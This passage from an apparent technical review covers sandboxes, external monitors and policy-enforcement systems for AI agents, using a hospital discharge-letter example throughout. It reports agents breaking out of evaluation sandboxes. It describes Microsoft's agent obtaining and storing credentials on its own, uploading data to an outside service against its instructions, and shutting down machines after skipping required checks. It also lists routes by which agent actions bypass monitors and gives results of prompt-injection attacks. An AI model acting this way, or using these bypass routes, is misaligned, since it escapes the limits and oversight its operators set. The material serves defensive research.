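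NemoClaw has been in early preview since 16 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* warns that companies that treat NemoClaw as sufficient governance "will be underprotected". It calls for controls outside the agent wherever agents operate, including in programming tools and software that coordinates several agents.

Keeping such a stack current takes work. Existing sandboxes keep their old software after a NemoClaw update, so NVIDIA provides a separate command to inspect or rebuild them. NVIDIA ties a NemoClaw release to one reviewed version of OpenShell. This makes it harder to slip in altered software, but it can also delay repairs, because users may have to wait for NemoClaw to adopt a fixed version. The delay matters because OpenShell has had vulnerabilities. OpenShell has reached version 0.1, for which NVIDIA promises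 a stable release schedule.

### A monitor on separate hardware

In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Open Agent Safety Platform after several leading AI developers reported that agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them during evaluations. The platform combines OpenShell with a monitor called Sentry. Sentry runs on separate hardware because an agent that escaped its sandbox and took control of the host computer might also be able to alter a supervisor running there. The hardware is a BlueField-4 *data processing unit*, a network device with its own processor, which the host's software does not control.

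In NVIDIA's October account (2026), this device sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. An agent needs the model to choose each new step, so Sentry can stop the agent by cutting that connection. Sentry includes a gateway called DOCA Tower, which inspects traffic in both directions. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's machine from outside, so it doesn't rely on the agent's report of its own actions.

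According to the post's machine-generated summary, DOCA Tower also applies Open Policy Agent rules and uses specialised AI models to look for changes in an agent's behaviour. These models will sometimes miss problems and block legitimate actions, like the judges Ray tested. The written rules run on the same engine as OpenShell's, so a hospital that copied a faulty rule from one layer to the other would have the fault in both.

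Cutting off the model may not fully stop an agent, because a script that the agent has already started could keep running. Sentry would need its other controls to contain that script. The hospital would also need to run its local model on a different machine from the agent, because calls within one machine wouldn't pass through the device. Sentry has to decrypt a call to inspect it, so the patient's record would pass in readable form through one more component that the hospital has to secure.

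OpenShell is free to download, but Sentry needs BlueField-4 hardware. NVIDIA presents the platform as a reference design, a plan for combining its products, and pairs BlueField-4 with its Vera data-centre processors. A hospital would be more likely to encounter Sentry through a cloud provider than to install it for discharge letters. NVIDIA claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds", but no outside group appears to have published a test of Sentry. A fast response also helps only against threats that the monitor recognises.

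### Four ordinary failures at Microsoft

Microsoft first built Azure SRE Agent with roughly the single-program design, keeping the harness, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials on one machine. Microsoft describes four failures that led it to rebuild the system, and none involved an attacker.

In an early test, the agent's temporary key expired for GitHub, a service that stores code. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out how the harness logged in, and prompted a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new keys to disk for later use. The researcher's involvement didn't prevent this, because the agent itself presented the request.

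The agent also lacked a tool for reading images. When someone asked it to interpret a screenshot, it found a free online text-recognition service and uploaded the image. This was only a test image, but the agent could have sent customer data the same way, because the network allowed such uploads even though the prompt prohibited them.

Microsoft responded to both failures by moving the tools and model-written code into a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and keeping the harness outside. The agent can act freely inside the microVM, for example by installing packages, but it cannot read or change the harness. The microVM can reach only permitted addresses. Microsoft chose a microVM over a container because containers share the host's kernel.

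Programs in the microVM receive a *handle*, which a proxy outside the microVM exchanges for a real credential. A list of permitted addresses would not protect the credentials, because the agent has to reach GitHub and a thief could post a stolen credential there. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, such as sending changes to a particular branch. OpenShell's placeholder is less restrictive and works for any request that the policy and the list of addresses allow.

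Such a proxy would not have prevented the third failure, in which the agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. The agent was allowed to read the code, and the password came with it as ordinary data. Microsoft is now piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. OpenShell has an optional filter on outgoing requests, but it initially recognises only keys that begin with "sk-", and NVIDIA describes it as best-effort. Neither filter would do much for the hospital's main concern, because the agent has to read the patient's diagnosis to write the letter, and a diagnosis has no fixed format that a simple filter could detect.

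The fourth failure involved no secret. Microsoft had instructed the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case where a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. It had valid permission, and the action took a path that the approval policy did not cover. An external check that failed closed would have stopped the shutdown, provided every path to a shutdown went through it.

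In production, Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, holds every change for human approval and blocks deletions. It is also building a guard outside the agent's reasoning that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. Low-risk actions would then go ahead without human approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design.

If a whole team shares one agent, a junior member might use it to do something only an administrator may do, or teach it something that later affects an administrator's session. To prevent this, Microsoft sets the available tools, memory and credentials according to the user's role before the model starts work. A hospital would need something similar if nurses, doctors and administrators shared one agent.

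Microsoft gives no incident counts from before and after the rebuild, so its account cannot show how much safer the new design is. Microsoft also acknowledges two more recent gaps, which it says it has closed. It had blocked an action through one tool, but the action was still possible through another channel. An MCP server could also expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change.

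Evidence from NVIDIA suggests that the original problems were not unique to this product. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers repeatedly found missing access controls, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted network access and exposed secrets in the agents they assessed over six months.

### Where the decision, the credentials and the human go

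| | OpenShell | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inside the sandbox | Outside the microVM, in a trusted runtime |
| Decision on outgoing requests | Supervisor outside the sandbox | Proxy outside the microVM |
| Credentials | Outside; the agent's placeholder works at listed addresses | Outside; the agent's handle works once, for one call |
| Human | Approves changes to the network rules | Approves each change to a production system |

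NVIDIA puts the harness inside the sandbox because it wants to run other companies' harnesses unmodified and so treats them as untrusted. Microsoft writes its own harness, so it can keep it outside the sandbox and use it to enforce policy, provided that the model's code cannot reach it. The hospital has a small harness of its own and could do either. Putting it inside the sandbox would reduce the damage from a bug in the harness, because the supervisor would still check its requests.

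A gateway between the harness and its tools is a lighter option, and an organisation can use Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as one. A gateway can check calls, hold the tools' credentials, and pause a call until a person approves it. But it does not by itself confine the agent's process. If the harness can run shell commands or open its own network connections, some actions will bypass the gateway. The hospital would need to combine it with a sandbox that can connect out only through the gateway.

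Neither company's account gives enough information to estimate how much delay these controls add. According to the machine-generated summary of NVIDIA's October post, the cloud company CoreWeave measured sandboxes starting more than three times as fast on a Vera processor as on a leading competitor. That comparison doesn't show how much time the controls add on either processor. A fixed rule probably adds little time to a model call that takes seconds. Checks that use a model are likely to be slower, and NVIDIA devoted a post on 1 December 2026 to reducing their delay.

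The number of human approvals depends on what requires approval. Under OpenShell, an operator steps in when the agent needs a new destination, which should be rare for a discharge agent with three connections and common for one doing open-ended research. Microsoft's current rule requires a decision for every change, and NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* sets the same requirement in the first phase of its design for company workspaces. Microsoft complains that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is "still operating the system one click at a time". Approving each discharge letter would add little work at the hospital, because a doctor has to read and sign it anyway.

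## Experiments with policy checks outside the model

To measure a control's effect, researchers give an agent the same tasks under different conditions, for example with rules in its prompt and then with a separate program enforcing them. They count the forbidden actions that went through and, in most studies, the tasks the agent still finished.

### Rules that depend on facts the model never sees

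*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies office requests with no attacker involved. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The folder contains three files with harmless names. Only managers and personnel staff may read one of them, but nothing the agent can see reveals this restriction, so an agent that shares the whole folder as asked breaks the rule.

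Wu and Gong's benchmark has 60 risky cases like this and 60 similar but safe ones. Other risky cases include writing to a lawyer who no longer works for the company, and sending a partner a summary based partly on an internal report. They ran five models on all the cases and reviewed every transcript by hand. They then repeated the test with the organisation's general rules in the prompt, but without the facts needed to apply them, such as which file is restricted.

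| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases, no rules | Violations with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |
| All models | 286 of 300 (95.3%) | 122 of 300 (40.7%) |

The rules more than halved the violations, although the models still couldn't look up the relevant facts. The models probably just became more cautious. The test doesn't show whether this caution also stopped the models from doing useful work, because Wu and Gong counted violations in the safe cases, not completed tasks. The prompt in the first condition also told the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong think probably raised the violation rate.

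The external checker, Sentinel, has a database of people, documents and restrictions. When the agent proposes an outgoing action, Sentinel works out how the action would change the database and tests the result against seven rules. In the runs without rules in the prompt, it blocked 267 of 304 violations (88%) and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 acceptable runs. It requested clarification for 10 of the 37 violations it did not block. A simple filter that searched the visible text for signs such as salary terms caught only 40% of the violations.

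Sentinel had facts that the models lacked, and Wu and Gong did not test a model that had the same database, so their results don't establish how much of Sentinel's success came from its position outside the model. Sentinel did depend heavily on those facts. In a separate test, it caught every violation when its database was complete, but an average of 87% when a random tenth of the people and documents was missing, and 52% when half was missing.

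Wu and Gong also applied Sentinel to finished transcripts. Ray shows that scores from runs in which nothing was blocked do not necessarily predict what happens once refusals change the agent's behaviour.

### Tracking where data came from

When an attacker may use prompt injection, a checker must determine whether untrusted text could have influenced an action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that plans the task.

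For the discharge letter, a planning model would see only the doctor's request and write a short program that reads the record of patient 48213, extracts the drug names, fetches the guidance page for each drug, and drafts the letter. A second model, with no tools, would do the extracting and drafting. An interpreter would run the program and tag each value with its source and permitted readers. Hidden text in a guidance page couldn't add another web request, because the program would already be complete. Before sending data out, the interpreter would check the data's tags against the destination. The drug names come from the patient's record, so the hospital would need a rule that lets them go to the guidance site.

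CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan and that tagged data goes only where the rules allow. These guarantees assume that the tags are correct and the user's request is trustworthy, so a doctor who pasted hostile text into the request could defeat them. CaMeL does not guarantee a correct letter, because hidden text could still make the drafting model write the wrong dose. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated side channels, which let an observer infer information from the pattern of an agent's actions.

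Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise the original CaMeL results. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

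*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and lets the model plan as it goes. Each label marks an item as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. A text based on several items is untrusted if any of them is, and only people permitted to read all of them may read it. For example, if the doctor, nurse and pharmacist may read a patient's record, and the doctor, pharmacist and ward manager may read a staff memo, only the doctor and pharmacist may read a text that draws on both.

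FIDES refuses a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. This rule would block most such actions by an ordinary agent once it had read a web page. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to other tools without reading. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model can have an isolated model answer a question about them in a restricted format. For example, the isolated model might be allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a page advises a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function. A hostile page could cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass a command to the planning model.

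If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*: restricted data never flows directly to someone who isn't allowed to have it. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Preventing such inferences would require barring the agent from publicly visible actions after it reads confidential data, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

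In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With FIDES's policy checks off, 21 succeeded, so hiding untrusted text from the model did not stop every attack by itself. AgentDojo and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Rules over tool calls and their history

CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans, whereas Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For the discharge letter, one rule could allow the record-reading tool only for patient 48213, and another could allow the web tool only for the drug reference site. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. OpenShell can enforce similar limits on web addresses, but Progent can also apply them to the arguments of an MCP call.

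Progent's rules can change during a task. Suppose the patient is a newborn whose record refers to the mother's record, and a model proposes a rule that would let the agent read the mother's record. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy *P* allows. Reading the mother's record is a new permission, so it needs approval.

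Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval. It assumes that the user's request is benign and that whoever approves expansions judges them well. It does not protect against harm the agent can do within its existing permissions.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

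A Progent rule concerns a single call. FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also records which earlier events could have influenced the call. People write its rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. The hospital could adapt one of the examples like this:

```
Deny(a) :- WebRequest(a), UsesRecord(a), UsesWebPage(a).
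```

This rule blocks action *a* if it is a web request and both a patient's record and a web page could have influenced it. Other rules carry these two marks from each event to every later event that depends on it. When the agent looks up apixaban, it has read the record but no web page, so FORGE allows the request. Once it has read the page, FORGE blocks any further web request. This prevents a hidden instruction from making the agent send the patient's details to a website, but also blocks a harmless lookup of another drug. Schneider's simpler rule would have blocked even the first lookup.

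FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will not take place, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events and their dependencies correctly. The policy also has to express what people want.

### The same rule in a prompt and in a monitor

Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with prompts in several settings. In one, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained an injected instruction to send top-secret files to an outside address. With a prompt that warned the agent against leaking data, the attack succeeded in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, the attack failed in all five trials, and the agent still completed a similar harmless task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the prompt was unreliable.

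Another test used a team of agents that researches whether drugs are linked to particular health outcomes. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 trials with GPT-4.1, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, because agents blocked by FORGE obtained approval and tried again. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

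A customer-service test provides better evidence because it used newer models and kept the written rules in the prompt in both conditions, so the only difference was whether FORGE also enforced them. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

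The airline gain came almost entirely from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by 31 percentage points. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Enforcement probably helped because the rules described how to do the job properly, such as which bookings a customer may cancel. An agent that broke a rule got an explanation and a chance to correct itself.

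### Useful work that the checks prevent

Checks against prompt injection usually reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. In every condition below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
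|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE enforcing the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE enforcing its authors' policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the policy by Palumbo and colleagues allowed almost twice as much work as the FIDES policy. The FIDES policy refuses consequential actions once untrusted text is in the context. The policy by Palumbo and colleagues checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source, so an agent that has read a web page can still send a message the user requested.

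The 33% figure probably understates what FIDES can do, because Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without FIDES's hidden variables. Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. FIDES completed 50% with the checks. Much of the loss was intentional, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

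What happens after a violation also affects how much work gets done. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, tested several responses on ASB, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
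| Stop the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The agent could still repeat the forbidden action if it received only an explanation, and it had to guess what to do next if it received only a refusal. OpenShell's refusals describe the violation, so they are closest to the combination in the last row.

Miculicich and colleagues also had a model judge directly whether each action complied with the policy. This method stopped every attack, as VeriGuard's written rules had, but it interfered more with legitimate work. The agent completed only 40% of tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard's rules.

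### Who writes the rules

The hospital can write a fixed policy for discharge letters because every letter needs the same few actions, but many agents do more varied work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this variety as a basic difficulty in applying least privilege to agents, because administrators usually write such policies for programs that perform fixed tasks. It adds that nobody has a reliable way to turn a policy in ordinary language into formal rules.

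Progent's main weakness on ASB was that a model wrote the rules for each task. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model's rules allowed them. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, Progent stopped every attack.

VeriGuard adds a mathematical check. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions that the function must satisfy, and a verification program proves that it does. In a test of access to databases of intensive-care patients, VeriGuard made the correct decision on every request, compared with 81% for a set of hard-coded rules from earlier research. But the proof doesn't establish that the model's conditions match what the hospital meant, and Miculicich and colleagues say users have to check this themselves. While the agent runs, another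 model extracts the facts for each decision from the agent's text, and it could make mistakes or be manipulated.

FORGE requires a complete policy before the agent starts, so it can't adapt the policy to an unfamiliar request. A model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a corresponding Datalog rule and that every Datalog rule has a basis in the original text.

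*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) provides some evidence for fixing the policy in advance. It tests agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from start to finish. When the policy was fixed before the agent saw any hostile text, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. When a model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the other three settings.

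### Adaptive attacks and newer agents

Most of the injection results above come from fixed lists of attacks that existed before the defence did. An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Narisetty and colleagues point out how misleading fixed lists have been. Researchers had published twelve defences that mostly relied on models to resist or recognise hostile text, and had reported almost no successful attacks against most of them. Adaptive attackers later beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

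External checks have had far less testing of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used a single handwritten attack template, and a weak model may not be able to carry out a more complicated attack.

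*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a much more persistent attacker, a model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easier, though, because it was looking for particular secrets known in advance.

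Newer models have also made some old tests too easy. In *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), none of a selection of existing benchmark attacks succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor (a filter that uses a model to find injected text) and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 40 cases, so CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

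*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, predicts that CaMeL will prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models get better at planning and writing code. The November result doesn't yet show this, although the tasks differ from those in the original study. *AgentDyn* (2026) also tests CaMeL and Progent on tasks where the agent discovers some of the steps along the way. It reports that agents often stop at these steps to ask the user for confirmation, and so complete substantially fewer tasks.

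The least favourable result comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to command-line agents. It tested each on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task per model. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. A likely reason for the poor result is that a command-line agent does nearly everything through one tool, so harm has to be detected from the text of a command instead of from a few well-defined arguments.

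## Measurements of which actions a control can see

Most of the experiments so far tested checks on tool calls, which can stop an action only if it reaches them. But a tool can start a second program, which can then write files or connect to the network without another tool call. Anderson's first requirement was that the system always invoke the monitor. Toyoda and colleagues use the test framework *guardscope* to measure how far the controls around agents meet this requirement.

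### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 *action paths*, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect. Some are calls over HTTP (the web's protocol) or a local channel to a *tool server*, a separate program that offers tools to the harness. In others, the harness runs a function itself, starts a program, opens a network connection or delegates to another agent. The list also includes less obvious routes, such as leaving a task with the machine's scheduler. The team compiled the list by studying real harnesses and comparing proposals with two AI models, so other researchers might divide the paths differently.

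They then consider eight placements for a control, the first being no control. Three use a gateway: one that receives only HTTP tool calls, one that adds a block on direct network connections, and one that also receives local tool calls. The other four are the harness's own permission system, that system plus a gateway, a policy engine inside the harness process, and a control in the operating system's kernel.

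An action is *checked* if its path crosses an enforcement point, and *bypassed* if it takes effect without crossing one. An action is *prevented* if something other than the policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses every direct connection. Some results are *conditional*, because they depend on how the organisation has connected the parts.

A control can check a harmful action and still allow it if the policy is badly written. A correct refusal can also come too late. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks. Five can ask a person to approve an action before it runs, and in all five, a parallel action in the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding.

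Toyoda and colleagues worked out the following results from the designs, before running any tests:

| | Gateway for HTTP tool calls | Harness permission system | Kernel-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths checked, of 15 | 1, plus 3 conditional | 5, plus 1 conditional | 13, plus 1 conditional |
| Information about the action | Tool name, arguments, request headers | Tool name, arguments, session context | File paths, network addresses, process history |
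| Records of unrelated activity | Few | Few | Many |

The kernel has the widest coverage because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. The one path it definitely misses is a function that changes only the harness's own memory.

Five paths cross no enforcement point in any design above the kernel:

- direct file or network operations by the harness process
- connections through another program on the same machine
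- tasks left with a scheduler
- background programs that outlive the tool call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The first of these is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example, but according to Anthropic's documentation, those tools follow Claude Code's permission rules. A harness can apparently check this path if its developers implement each file operation as a tool call.

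### What the test runs found

To test these predictions, *guardscope* replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. The actions exercise only four of the 15 paths. Seven of the actions are tool calls, and the other eight write files, access credentials, start programs or connect directly to the network.

Before each run, the software sends an action that the policy must refuse, to confirm that the control is working. During the run, a separate monitoring program called Tracee records what happens in the kernel. The software compares this record with the control's log, which has no entries for actions that never reached the control. If the kernel record contains an action but the log contains no decision about it, the action bypassed the control. A refusal counts only if the kernel record shows that the action didn't happen.

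The simplest gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Adding the network block prevented both direct network actions. The harness's permission system checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions.

The kernel-level control was ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and refusing one. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action. A control in the kernel could check far more, but it runs only at the *hooks* its developers have chosen, which are points in the kernel where extra code can inspect an event. ActPlane had no hook that covered the tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues had to run it on one particular version of the Linux kernel after it failed to load on two others.

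These results suggest which controls are worth combining, since a second control extends coverage only if it checks actions the first one misses. The permission system already checks every HTTP tool call, so adding a gateway for those calls covers no further actions. The gateway adds detail, such as the headers of each request, but the same eight actions bypassed both controls in the test. The permission system and ActPlane checked different actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, though Toyoda and colleagues tested them separately.

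Extra controls above the kernel generally add no coverage, but there are some exceptions. For example, a gateway may check a call that one tool makes to another tool server if the organisation routs that call through it. Blocking direct connections also helps, although it prevents the action instead of checking it. Neither measure lets the controls above the kernel check the five paths that bypass them all.

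Toyoda and colleagues measured four of the 15 paths and inferred the results for the other 11 from the designs. They replayed actions instead of using a live model, which made the runs repeatable, but the runs can't show how often a working agent uses an unchecked path. They also didn't measure whether the controls made good decisions or stopped real attacks.

### Gaps within one product

Claude Code has both a permission system and an operating-system sandbox, and they cover different actions. Anthropic explains that a permission rule for shell commands matches the command's text. The same program can run in another form that the rule doesn't match, so such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The sandbox limits what a shell command and any programs it starts can reach, but it doesn't cover Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (here, commands that users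 configure Claude Code to run automatically).

The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that both routes can reach the same protected data and that a control on one "does not automatically cover the other". To put everything behind a single boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

### One record request, two placements

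Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent for a letter about patient 48213, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to request the record of patient 48214. The tool that reads records runs on a tool server, and the hospital could place its control either at a gateway in front of that server or in the kernel of the agent's machine.

At the gateway, the request contains the tool's name and the number 48214. A policy engine can compare that number with the patient the doctor selected and refuse the request if they don't match. At the kernel, the event shows only that the harness sent data to the tool server's address. A request for the correct patient would look the same, so a kernel control could only allow both or block both. ActPlane, as tested, would probably not have checked either request.

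Suppose a script the agent left running in the background sends the same request straight to the record system, so the gateway never receives it. A kernel control can identify the script, the program that started it and the destination. If the hospital allows only the tool server to contact the record system, the control can block the connection without knowing which patient's record the script requested.

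For network traffic, OpenShell reduces the need to choose between these placements. Under Docker, the script's request would also have to pass through the supervisor, which can read the patient's number if it is in the web address. Actions that never leave the sandbox, such as changes to its files, still need a separate control.

### Why the kernel has little information about purpose

The kernel handles requests to open a file or send data, but it has no record of the doctor's instructions. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring system, is designed to recover some of this context by recording an agent's traffic with its model alongside kernel events. This can help an investigator work out why a program ran, but AgentSight doesn't block anything.

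Zheng and colleagues measured how much context real rules need. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, and found 1,127 rules about observable effects on a computer, such as file changes or commands. Only 26% specified everything a program would need to apply them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project. A program can't apply "run the full test suite before committing", for example, until someone specifies the test command. The remaining 9% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

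ActPlane therefore has an agent translate written rules into precise ones, which the kernel enforces. The agent can add restrictions while it works, but it can't weaken rules that were in place before it started. When ActPlane blocks an action, it returns an explanation, for example that the agent must run the tests first.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 190 coding sessions based on 38 rules. A session counted as a success if the agent corrected a violation or finished permitted work without wrongful interference. ActPlane succeeded in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45–49% for three controls that checked tool calls. Most of the difference came from sessions where the forbidden effect happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command.

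The explanations mattered as much as the placement. Without them, the same kernel engine detected almost as many violations, but its success rate fell to 53.7%. Agents complied after 31% of detections without an explanation and 98% with one.

These results are compatible with *guardscope*'s less favourable result. The 38 rules came from a set the kernel could enforce and mostly concerned programs and files on the agent's own machine, whereas the tool calls in *guardscope* went to separate servers. Zheng and colleagues promise only that "every event delivered to a configured hook is checked", which is weaker than Anderson's requirement because it excludes events that no hook covers.

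Their test on workplace tasks showed the same limit. Without ActPlane, an agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes made inside another service, such as a database. The hospital's record system is also a separate service, so ActPlane's results on coding tasks are a poor guide to how well it would protect patient records.

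### Adding context to kernel controls

A person can add context in advance. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel control that uses a list of files, each marked by a person as "allow", "deny" or "no egress". A program that reads a "no egress" file loses its network access, and the restriction then passes to other programs through files and several kinds of local connection. The kernel thus enforces a session label, which would also cover a background script that received the data.

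The system passed all 570 runs of its developers' security tests, but its label doesn't support a list of permitted destinations, so it would block the apixaban lookup, as Schneider's simple rule would. The label also covers only listed files and files in listed folders. For it to cover a record from the hospital's database, the hospital would have to save the record in a listed folder before the agent read it.

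Cui and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 19 security properties. It fully passed nine and passed the other ten only partly or not at all, in part because it had no check at the moment a program sends data. That gap probably also explains the network action it missed in *guardscope*. But the properties came from ContractWarden's own goals, and each ActPlane test ran only once.

The two teams also report very different slowdowns from ActPlane. Zheng and colleagues found that it added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent work, and no more than 8.4% to a large software build. Cui and colleagues measured increases of 33–61% on a virtual machine and 137–179% on a physical one, but their test programs did almost nothing except open and read files. The hospital's agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, so the lower figures are more relevant to it.

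A control can also try to infer the purpose from the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which derives a list of permitted operations from the request. If an operation doesn't match the list and could cause harm outside the agent's workspace, Argus pauses it and has a second model check whether it fits the request. Argus therefore again relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

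In tests with four models and 126 attack scenarios, an average of 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus. But 45.5% failed without it, mostly because Claude Opus 4.7 rejected nearly all attacks. With GPT-5.1, which followed almost every injected instruction, Argus raised the share of failed attacks from 2.7% to 61.1%, and the agent still completed 98% of its tasks. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks on the same model, but the agent completed only 77% of its tasks.

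Argus worked best when an attack produced activity that was unusual for the task, such as running an unexpected command or sending a credential to an outside server. In its three best categories, at least 73% of attacks failed for every model. When an attack used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests, only 20–47% failed for three of the four models. The leak that most concerns the hospital would put patient details in the address of a page on the permitted drug website. It would be one of these harder cases, because at the kernel level it would look like any other request to that site.

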